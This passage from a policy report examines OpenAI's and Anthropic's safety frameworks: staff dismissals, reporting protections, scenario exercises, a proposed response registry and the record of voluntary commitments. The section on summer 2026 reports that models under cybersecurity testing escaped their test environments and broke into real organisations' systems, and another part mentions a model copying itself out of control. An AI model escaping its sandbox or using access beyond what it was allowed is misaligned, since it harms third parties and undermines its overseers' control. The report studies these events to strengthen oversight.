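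Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side on October 8 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak has said that the company told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. The letter says that staff were developing the rules for the investigation as it went along, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had involved board members and senior executives in his work, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

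All three also deny leaking information for an article about Astra's design, which they say damaged their own work. They mention a rumor about a shared board-level memo and say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

Both accounts describe a dispute over handling information, and Wang admits that she opened a message she should not have seen. The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear and whether the conduct justified dismissal. The researchers give far more detail, but they are defending their reputations. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons to say little, but outsiders cannot test its claim without more detail. The company may have had good grounds for one dismissal and poor grounds for another.

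### What the dismissals changed

Some of the researchers' work was directly relevant to the framework. OpenAI's examples of safeguards against a misaligned model include having the model present its reasoning "faithfully and interpretably" so that people can review it. Korbak had been investigating why this reasoning had become harder to monitor in Astra-class models. Wang's program covered the same subject as the additional framework OpenAI had announced in September. OpenAI may have handed both projects to capable colleagues, but outsiders can't judge the projects' progress since then.

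The METR investigation was largely finished, so the dismissals did not stop it, but questions about it remained. A US Senate (2026) letter of September 9 had asked why OpenAI gave the investigators data from only a limited period, and whether METR and a second evaluator, Redwood, had unrestricted access to the records. OpenAI then dismissed the employee who probably knew most about its dealings with METR.

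The researchers mainly feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, lists METR as one of four organizations that would work inside the company, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

The four evaluators have narrower access than Altman promised in September, when he said evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the September promise an "overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back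 quietly. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks it may satisfy the weaker terms of the White House accord, which OpenAI cites. This does not prove that the dismissals narrowed the program, because OpenAI might have set the same limits without them.

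### Resignations at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on February 9, 2026, two weeks before the company dropped its promise to pause. His work was closely tied to the framework. In a public letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, including within the organization. He did not allege a breach of the policy, and there is no public evidence that his departure was connected to the policy rewrite or weakened any safeguard.

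Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew much more attention. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people saw his posts warning about the technology. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) says the resignation led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same legislation. Coxon had worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on evaluations or safeguards, so his resignation may have influenced legislation more than it disrupted Anthropic's framework.

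### Protections for staff who speak up

Anthropic's policy has the more detailed reporting rules. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously or by name, and can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, they can take it to a board member. The board receives a quarterly update that includes reports Anthropic could not confirm, and the company promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting. But these rules cover breaches of the policy, so they do little for an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak.

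OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework or about how the company carries it out. The details are in a separate Raising Concerns Policy. Employees can also ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendations, with some limits for sensitive material, which gives people outside the safety teams a way to notice a problem.

Employment contracts can discourage people from speaking after they leave. In May 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement clauses, which barred them from criticizing the company. Staff who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. The following month, Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a letter asking for better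 protection. Anthropic now promises in its policy that no non-disparagement clause will prevent people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

California's SB 53 also bars retaliation against risk staff who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities or to superiors. Embedded evaluators are another protection, because they can publish findings that employees have to keep confidential. The table gives a rough judgment of how much each protection would have helped if it had existed at the time.

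| Protection | Board crisis, 2023 | Superalignment team, 2024 | Dismissals, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reporting channel | No, because the board itself was a party to the dispute | Little, because the 20% promise was not part of the framework | Little, unless it allowed someone independent to review a dismissal |
| Limits on non-disparagement clauses | Little | Yes, because former staff could have described the shortage of computing power more freely | Little, because the researchers spoke publicly anyway |
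| Whistleblower law | No | Probably not, because a broken research promise may not count as a serious danger | Uncertain, because SB 53 does not clearly cover talking to an outside evaluator |
| Embedded evaluators | Little | Yes, if they could see how the company divided its computing power | Partly, because they could report which work had stopped |

Embedded evaluators look most useful because they can report that a team has shrunk or that nobody has finished a test, without having to show that anyone broke a rule. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well the company's internal tests detect behavior such as deception. Such a review could reveal a decline in quality that a published framework would not show, though six weeks is too short to follow the effects of a departure.

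The evaluators' limited contact with staff is a bigger problem here than in testing a model. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee may therefore say nothing. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to additional employees, but they would first have to know whom to ask for.

No protection in the table prevents a company from dismissing a safety employee and withholding the reason. At banks, the board's audit committee often has to approve the removal of the chief internal auditor, which partly solves the problem for a similar job. An AI company could require its board's safety committee to review the dismissal of anyone with a formal role in the framework. The committee could examine evidence that the company would not publish.

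### When turnover matters

People change jobs often in a fast-growing industry, and most departures do no lasting damage. In October 2024, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish, a change the company announced with a revised policy. OpenAI lost much of its safety leadership in 2024 but rewrote its framework the next year, added protections against biological weapons, and declared in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level. New people can also bring experience and question old assumptions. Balesni, for example, came to OpenAI from Apollo.

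This record is good evidence that the formal process continues when individuals leave. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the work, because a company can publish a test report on time even if its best testers have left. Quality is also at greater risk when several people who work on the same problem leave at once. Korbak and Balesni both studied how to monitor models' reasoning, so if only one of them had left, the other could have filled some of the gap.

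Companies could reduce this risk without trying to stop turnover. They could name a deputy for each key role and tell the board when a post has been empty for more than a few weeks. They could also require a minimum number of qualified people to review a model before its release, similar to the minimum staffing Williams and Freund suggested for Anthropic's safety goals. Because this rule could delay a product after many resignations, it would give a company a commercial reason to keep its safety staff.

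## What scenario exercises find in the frameworks

Most of the companies' troubles so far came one at a time, but a rival's release, a theft and a resignation could also overlap. Companies can rehearse such combinations, and the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for safety drills at least once a year. In the 2025 version, OpenAI gave drills a lower priority and turned to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards. Red-teaming can reveal that a filter fails, but it doesn't test whether the people in charge know who decides what to do next, as a drill would. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews and a roughly annual outside check that it followed its own procedures, but no drills.

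### Four ways to rehearse a plan

Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s, began by separating what was bound to happen from what was uncertain. His example was heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin, which makes a flood downstream almost certain within days. His team's first scenarios only combined the obvious uncertainties. Wack found that these scenarios helped the planners understand the oil market but gave managers no basis for a decision.

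For his next set of scenarios at Shell, Pierre Wack took the managers' own expectation, that oil would stay cheap and plentiful, and worked out what would have to be true for it to hold. It required several unlikely things at once, including huge new discoveries and producing countries willing to pump as much as consumers wanted. When Arab producers cut supplies in October 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about a shortage. Nobody can measure how much this helped, because we can't observe how Shell would have done without the scenarios. Applied to AI, the method would treat the spread of hacking ability, which OpenAI itself expects, as already bound to happen.

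The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein made popular in 2007, takes less than an afternoon. The project leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the leader uses it to improve the plan. Writing alone first matters because people who would not criticize a colleague's plan will often explain a failure they have been told to assume. For a safety framework, the team could imagine that a model has caused a catastrophe even though the staff followed every rule, which directs attention to gaps in the text instead of carelessness.

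Klein drew on a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave more explanations for an event when they treated it as certain. The method is an easy way to find explanations to examine more closely, though more explanations are not necessarily better ones.

Robust Decision Making, a method developed by researchers at RAND, tests one plan against many possible futures to find where it fails. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contrasts it with planning that starts from a forecast. People who disagree about the forecast cannot agree on a plan, and a plan built on a wrong forecast fails. Analysts who use the RAND method choose a plan and a measure of success, vary the uncertain conditions, and record the result in each of hundreds of futures. They then look for what the failures have in common, change the plan,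 and repeat the test.

A small scenario exercise with invented numbers can test Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model while the company is clearly ahead. If its lead could be anything from 1 to 12 months, and making the model safe could take anything from 1 to 24, there are 288 possible futures, counting in whole months. The delay is long enough only if the safety work takes no longer than the lead, which is true in 78 of them, or 27%. The plan's chance of success is still unknown, because nobody knows how likely each future is. The useful result is that the plan fails whenever the safety work takes longer than the lead, so refining the company's internal procedures won't help much in those cases. An analyst might next test a plan in which rivals have to wait too, which would probably fail when a developer outside the agreement catches up.

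A tabletop game is the only one of the four methods in which someone tries to exploit the plan's weaknesses. Facilitators give people roles, such as a company's chief executive or a government minister, and describe a situation. The players negotiate and choose their moves, often in secret. The facilitators decide what follows, sometimes with dice, and may add a crisis. After several rounds, everyone discusses what happened.

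### What exercises about AI have found

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its scenario *AI 2027*. The group's later *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* offers a test that one person can carry out by trying to write a plausible story in which a proposed policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting on their incentives. The test is used to strengthen a particular plan, unlike scenario planning, which explores many possible futures.

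The group's plan called for the United States and China to agree on a pause before either built an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers. When the writers reached that point in the story, they realized that neither country could check the other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back and added a crash program to develop it earlier.

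Another of the group's examples is about laws that make AI companies liable for harm. In the story, a leading developer suspects that its best internal model is misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The developer must choose between losing control of the model and losing its lead, and liability does not affect the choice. Some promises in safety frameworks also do poorly on the same test. Anthropic's Risk Reports can inform the public, but they come out too rarely to affect a story whose main decision takes two weeks. A scenario writer also can't describe what a promise of "appropriate" safeguards does until someone specifies which filter changes and when.

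AI Futures Project treats the test as a minimum, like requiring a blueprint from a builder who bids for a contract. A good blueprint is not enough to win the contract, but a builder without one should not get it. The group also warns that people can become attached to one scenario and prepare only for that one.

Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game in which teams play governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games played over four years. Races between the teams made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of a game. Several events of 2026 fit this pattern, including the dispute over distillation and the breach at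 Hugging Face. But the paper's findings are the facilitators' impressions, not results from a controlled experiment, and a game's rules partly determine how often its players race.

Neither exercise was designed to test a particular company's framework. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, came close to doing so in a set of scenarios about advanced AI that it built between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 factors that could shape the future. In one, a leading company crosses a threshold in its responsible scaling policy without the required safeguards, and so should, at least in theory, have to pause. The researchers left this out of their nine core factors, partly because they were very unsure whether the company would "find a way to continue scaling".

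People whose job was to imagine AI companies' futures could not tell from a published promise to pause whether a company would do so. This was an early warning of how little outsiders could learn from the frameworks. Anthropic removed the promise ten months after the project's cutoff date.

The project also shows why nobody should infer probabilities from a set of scenarios. Nine true-or-false factors give 512 combinations. The researchers discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. They left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That choice is sensible for planning, but it means the share of scenarios that include a disaster does not indicate how likely a disaster is.

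Detail makes this problem worse. If a story contains three unrelated events, each with a 10% chance of happening in a given month, the chance that all three happen that month is 0.1%. Yet a vivid account of all three can feel more convincing than any one of them alone. AI Futures Project acknowledges this effect, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic, and writes several scenarios partly to counter it.

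Games are also poor evidence of how people behave when the stakes are real. A player who pauses a model loses no revenue or share value, and an afternoon's exercise cannot recreate the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. Assuming that everyone follows their incentives can also mislead. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's essay objected that President Trump's government often acts on impulse, against any identifiable interest. The government's contradictory treatment of Anthropic in 2026 may be an example. The record of past promises is better evidence of how companies act under pressure.

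### The coordination gap

A game can also show what happens when several organizations each follow a reasonable plan but the plans do not fit together. Mengesha thinks this lack of coordination is the main weakness of the frameworks. They focus almost entirely on preventing failures and provide little for what comes after, when companies, cloud providers, regulators and the operators of power grids or hospitals would have to act together. These organizations would then be having critical conversations for the first time during a crisis.

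Mengesha gives four examples for which the frameworks have no clear triggers or procedures:

1. A cyberattack disrupts the biosafety systems of a research laboratory.
2. Criminals use AI agents on a large scale, or the agents themselves commit crimes.
3. A model copies itself out of the company's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is.
4. Long use of a model causes serious psychological harm to vulnerable people.

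The first scenario is hard for the frameworks because they treat cybersecurity and biology as separate categories, each with its own thresholds. The third is hard to classify because the event is neither harmless nor clearly a catastrophe.

Mengesha's explanation is economic. Preparing for a shared emergency costs the company that prepares but benefits everyone, so each company prefers that others pay. Writing down its plans in advance also leaves a company less room to negotiate. Uncertainty about others makes this worse. In experiments modeled on climate change, people pay into a common fund to prevent a disaster. Contributions collapse when people do not know how much money is needed, even though they all want the fund to succeed.

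Other fields have dealt with parts of this problem. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a set time. Nuclear regulators use a common scale for the severity of accidents, so they don't have to argue about terms during an accident. AI companies have no such scale, and their only comparable reporting deadlines are new state ones that cover some incidents.

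Stelling and colleagues found that most companies hedge their commitments to withhold models that lack the required safeguards. Mengesha treats these commitments as firm and so overstates how strong the frameworks are on prevention. Mengesha's argument about coordination still holds, and weaker prevention makes coordination more urgent.

### The proposed Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that concerns them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organization would do and which resources it had set aside. One entry might read: "If we confirm that someone has copied the weights of a model at our High level,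 we will tell the registry within 24 hours and assign 20 engineers to help the makers of vulnerable software."

The authority would date the filings, put them in a standard form and look for gaps, overlaps and conflicts, such as two companies relying on the same cloud provider's emergency staff. The public could see the list of scenarios, but only the authority and the organizations involved would read the plans, since security details could help an attacker. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios.

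Several incentives are meant to encourage companies to file honestly. A company with good plans might get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or a better chance at government contracts. It might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if its declared trigger occurred and it did nothing. Regular scoring would determine how closely auditors examined it.

Just as SB 53 gives a company a reason to write a cautious framework, the bond gives it a reason to define its trigger narrowly, because it loses money only if it ignores that trigger. Scoring the quality of plans could counter this, but only if the panel is willing to give a powerful company a bad score. Mengesha recognizes that organizations may file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, that regulated companies may try to capture the panel, and that everyone may feel safer than they should once the plans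 are filed.

After the Pentagon dispute, companies might also reasonably hesitate to file a plan with the government that describes which official orders they would refuse. Competitors that exchange plans for responding to each other's releases would need to be sure they were not breaking competition law. A registry limited to thefts and accidents, where the companies' interests are closest, would avoid most of these problems. Mengesha favors starting small in any case, with one country or a group of willing companies, a short list of scenarios, someone to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises.

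### What happened in the summer of 2026

The test incidents of that summer allow a partial check of the argument, because several companies discovered the same kind of failure within weeks. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and had broken in during a test. OpenAI's security team had also noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack when the two companies made contact.

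OpenAI was slow to release more detail. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that executives at other AI companies were demanding more information, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. On July 28, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts on other services, and said it was notifying the services' owners. It published the full report 36 days after its first announcement, on August 26. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

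OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests, as described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On July 23, the company began to review 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By July 24, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic sent notices to the organizations and to Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, on July 27, and told the public on July 30. The two organizations it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third.

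This record supports Mengesha on some points. Hugging Face had to investigate an attack without knowing that a well-known AI company could explain it. The organizations that Claude entered learned of it up to three months late. When Hugging Face tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with leading AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI gave it access to less restricted models only afterward. A filed plan for helping the victim of an AI-driven attack could have settled in advance whether to give the victim that access.

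On other points, the companies coordinated fairly well without a registry. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, published its findings a week later and urged other developers to do similar reviews. Both companies brought in METR. Anthropic gave it access to test records from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it, initially for eight weeks. OpenAI also quickly issued a different kind of warning. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on August 7, the day after the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra.

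Anthropic could not warn anyone between April and July because it did not know that anything had happened. This was the longest delay, and it had little to do with coordination, so a registry cannot fix it directly. A registry might have helped indirectly if a scenario about escaped test models had prompted the company to search its records sooner. The panel could easily have foreseen such a scenario, because OpenAI's 2025 framework had already warned that a model with strong hacking skills and enough independence might get around "sandboxing", the isolation of a model from other systems. But that framework had no rule about notifying a stranger whose servers the model reached.

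Both companies changed their practices much faster than their frameworks. On August 18, OpenAI described a new monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is one of the clearest if-then commitments any AI company has published, with a condition, a deadline and named teams, but it is in a blog post rather than in OpenAI's framework.

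Anthropic also made its changes outside its framework, and the version of its policy from before the incidents was still in force in early December. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes rules that Anthropic asked every outside organization to accept before testing an unreleased model with weakened cybersecurity safeguards. Testers should isolate the model from the internet by default, verify this before each test and monitor the model in real time. They should also give the model instructions about what it may access instead of assurances about its surroundings, because Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access.

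It matters where a rule is written because Anthropic has promised to record every change to its policy and publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It has made no such promise about its rules for testers, so it could relax them without telling anyone.

### Three events in one month

A worked example can test how the current texts handle several outside events at once. In this one, Anthropic, under version 3.4 of its policy, and OpenAI, under its two frameworks, go through the same hypothetical month.

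On day 1, a rival publishes the weights of a model that has hardly any safeguards and helps novices make known biological weapons. On day 9, the company discovers that a foreign intelligence agency has copied the weights of its best released model. On day 16, a key person resigns (the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI). The company plans to release a stronger model on day 26. In the table, "no rule" marks each point that the texts leave open.

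| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: reassess the risk after the rival's release | Keeps its existing biological protections. No rule on when to reassess | May consider its adjustment clause. No rule on when to reassess |
| Day 9: review the theft urgently | No rule, and the next Risk Report may be months away | Can ask the advisory group for a fast-track review |
| Day 9: warn people outside the company | May give public notice if the theft involved a serious breach of the policy. No rule otherwise | Makes the reports that the law requires. No rule on warning defenders |
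| Day 9: keep offering the stolen model or withdraw it | No rule | No rule |
| Day 16: replace the person who resigned | Must maintain the post. No rule on a deputy or a deadline | Executives appoint a new chair. No rule on a deputy or a deadline |
| Day 20: change the framework in response | The chief executive and the officer propose changes and the board approves them. No rule for when the officer's post is empty | The advisory group makes a recommendation and executives decide, without the group if necessary |
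| Day 26: release the stronger model | The chief executive and the officer decide. No rule on waiting until the company understands the theft | Must first sufficiently minimize the risks. No rule on waiting until the company understands the theft |
| Any day: consider the three events together | No rule | No rule |

Anthropic's policy leaves something open at all eight points, and OpenAI's frameworks do so at six. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic because its separate document for SB 53 has to cover incident response. OpenAI also has separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents, which its governance framework only summarizes. Where a rule is missing, outsiders cannot predict what a company would do or hold it to anything afterward, though the company may still act, as happened over the summer.

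The most serious problems come from interactions between the events. OpenAI's fast track, the best emergency provision in either company's texts, is meant for a risk of severe harm that develops rapidly. The chair of the advisory group is supposed to coordinate the immediate response with the company's executives, but in this example the chair leaves a week after the company discovers the theft. The executives could still act alone, but they would lose their main safety adviser halfway through the emergency.

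At Anthropic, the officer's post would be empty when someone had to decide whether the stolen copy counts as background risk. If it does, the theft and the rival's release would both support the argument that the new model adds little risk. A new officer, perhaps only days into the job, would have to judge that argument before day 26.

OpenAI could face a similar question if the agency passed the stolen model to a developer in the agency's country, which then offered it without filters. The adjustment clause does not exclude systems built from OpenAI's stolen weights, so OpenAI could use its failure to protect one model to justify weaker safeguards on the next.

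These three events are also more likely to coincide than unrelated ones. A theft can lead someone to resign, either because they take the blame or because they had warned about it and were ignored. A rival's release can push a company to rush out its own model while its security team is still investigating the theft.

A short addition to each framework would close most of the gaps. Besides naming deputies, the company could require the board's safety committee to meet within three days of a confirmed theft. If two or more outside events happened within 30 days, it could require a written review of their combined effect before the next release. A tabletop game could then test whether people can follow these rules. The first run should probably leave it unclear whether a theft has happened, because a company might not know for weeks whether anyone had taken the weights, and a rule that requires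 confirmation would have no effect during that time.

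## What the record of voluntary commitments predicts

Scenario exercises can reveal a missing rule, but not how likely a company is to follow the rules it already has. A forecaster can estimate that likelihood by looking at whether companies kept similar promises.

### The outside view

In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky noticed that people planning a project tend to forecast from its details and ignore how similar projects went. Kahneman had seen this on a team writing a school textbook on decision-making. The members, including an expert on school curricula, expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the expert how comparable teams had done, and the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years. Kahneman later called the team's original estimate the inside view and a forecast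 from comparable cases the outside view.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed this idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past cases, finds out how they ended, and adjusts for what is different about the new one. Flyvbjerg found that rail projects cost on average about 45% more than planned. Someone planning a railway budgeted at $1 billion should therefore start with an estimate of $1.45 billion and change it only for a good reason.

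Safety frameworks have no large class of close matches, so it makes sense to try several classes and see how far their answers differ.

### What happened when chemical companies regulated themselves

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the whole chemical industry fell, and at the end of the decade the main US trade association started a program called Responsible Care. It required members to adopt more than 100 management practices for preventing pollution, running plants safely and dealing with neighbors. Members set their own targets and graded their own progress, much as Anthropic does with its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The association could expel members who did not comply but had not expelled any.

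King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Members did not improve faster than other companies. In the simpler analyses they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for lasting differences between companies. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the program failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed it.

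Companies with worse emissions for their sector were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have hidden poor performance by making careful and careless companies look alike. They also suggest that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more accurately.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Anyone who looked only at the members would probably have called the program a success.

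A later study with more years of data was more negative. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by the same researchers, estimated that the program cut the likelihood of serious accidents at members' plants by 69%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. This result is less certain because it was significant only at the 10% level. Members' plants had more accidents than others, so the benefit appears only after a statistical correction for which companies chose to join.

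The researchers explain the difference by saying that safety paid for itself. Fewer accidents meant lower insurance and liability costs, and managers could achieve a lot just by being more attentive. Cutting pollution required expensive new equipment and often brought the company nothing in return. If AI companies behave similarly, they should keep promises to build misuse filters, which protect their reputations and customers, more reliably than promises to hold back a product.

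From 2005, the association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. The auditors checked that a company had a system for managing its goals but did not require a particular level of pollution. Illinois's audits of AI developers may have the same weakness, since they will not judge the frameworks themselves.

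Audits do sometimes work. In an early draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite two careful studies of another environmental standard, ISO 14001, in which certified plants cut their emissions more than others. They also report that government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

*Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), by the British bird conservation charity RSPB, covers 161 voluntary schemes in many industries. Of the schemes that the RSPB could score on their targets, 64% did poorly, which generally meant missing most of them. Schemes did better if they accompanied other policies or if the government credibly threatened to regulate. Among schemes with either advantage, 34% had no low scores on the measures the RSPB could assess, compared with 8% of the rest. The RSPB campaigns for environmental regulation.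 For most schemes, it could not tell whether the scheme had caused the changes it observed.

Researchers who study self-regulation broadly agree that it works better under an outside threat. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King writes that effective programs rely on impartial checks and on pressure from outside groups or possible government action. The American nuclear industry has both the checks and the pressure. King and Lenox report that its association twice gave the government regulator its own assessment of a member, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

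### How AI companies treated earlier promises

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its AI systems. They looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

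The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did best where keeping a promise also helped their business. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. They did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits its other figures.) Only Anthropic indicated that it had a program to detect insider threats.

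These scores may understate compliance because they measure disclosure, and a company may protect its weights well without revealing its methods to attackers. Some of the companies also hardly develop models, so the promise about weights barely applied to them. The scores may also overstate the effect of the commitments, because the researchers gave credit for steps a company might have taken anyway and had no comparison group like the one that changed the assessment of Responsible Care.

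Of the six companies whose leaders signed the White House accord of September 2026, all but xAI had also made the 2023 commitments, and those five averaged 71%. This suggests that the signatories will carry out much of the accord, and that the least visible parts, such as internal controls, will be the hardest to confirm. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a progress report six months after making a commitment, which for the accord would be the end of March 2027.

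The promises at the 2024 Seoul summit were more demanding. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risk below them. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, they also agreed to publish details of the thresholds before the next summit, in early 2025.

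Soon after that deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen original signatories had not met every part of the commitment. By November 2025 there were twenty signatories, and eight had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* mentions related documents from two of the eight, a summary of existing practices from IBM and a framework from Samsung for AI that runs on its devices. The deadline probably did some good, since more than half of the frameworks came out in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

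Publishing a document is the easy part of the Seoul commitment, and only 60% of the companies had done it. No signatory has publicly said that its safeguards could not keep the risk below its threshold, so the harder part, not developing or deploying a model in that case, remains untested.

### How companies changed their own frameworks

The frameworks' revisions are another source of evidence. Anthropic keeps a change log, OpenAI explained its 2025 rewrite in an announcement, and Google DeepMind described its two 2025 revisions in similar posts. The table lists the main changes and shows whether each one required more or less of the company.

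| Change | Stated reason | Marking | What is disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: full tests every six months instead of three | Frequent tests left too little time to improve them | Looser | Slower tests may be better ones |
| Anthropic, October 2024: new threshold for models that advance AI research | Progress could outpace the company's ability to assess risk | Tighter | Little |
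| Anthropic, by March 2025: no more promise to plan its finances for a pause | None in the change log | Looser | It could still plan privately |
| Anthropic, May 2025: more insiders excluded from its security standard | The relevant dangers did not require protection against them | Looser | Depends on how likely a theft is |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no more promise to pause | Competitors would continue | Looser | The old promise had an emergency exception |
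| Anthropic, February 2026: new Risk Reports and Roadmap | To inform the public and motivate staff | Tighter | It grades itself |
| Anthropic, April 2026: its trust can demand an outside review | None in the change log | Tighter | The trust may never ask |
| Anthropic, July 2026: narrower threshold for automated research | Steady progress would not be the danger it had in mind | Looser | It may only correct the wording |
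| OpenAI, April 2025: new adjustment clause | Rivals may release risky models | Looser | It has conditions, and OpenAI must announce its use |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion removed from the framework | Other policies will handle it | Looser | Those policies may work as well |
| OpenAI, April 2025: separate reports on safeguards | To show how it designs and checks them | Tighter | Executives still decide |
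| OpenAI, April 2025: two danger levels instead of four | To tie each level to specific actions | Neutral | The lower levels gave an early warning |
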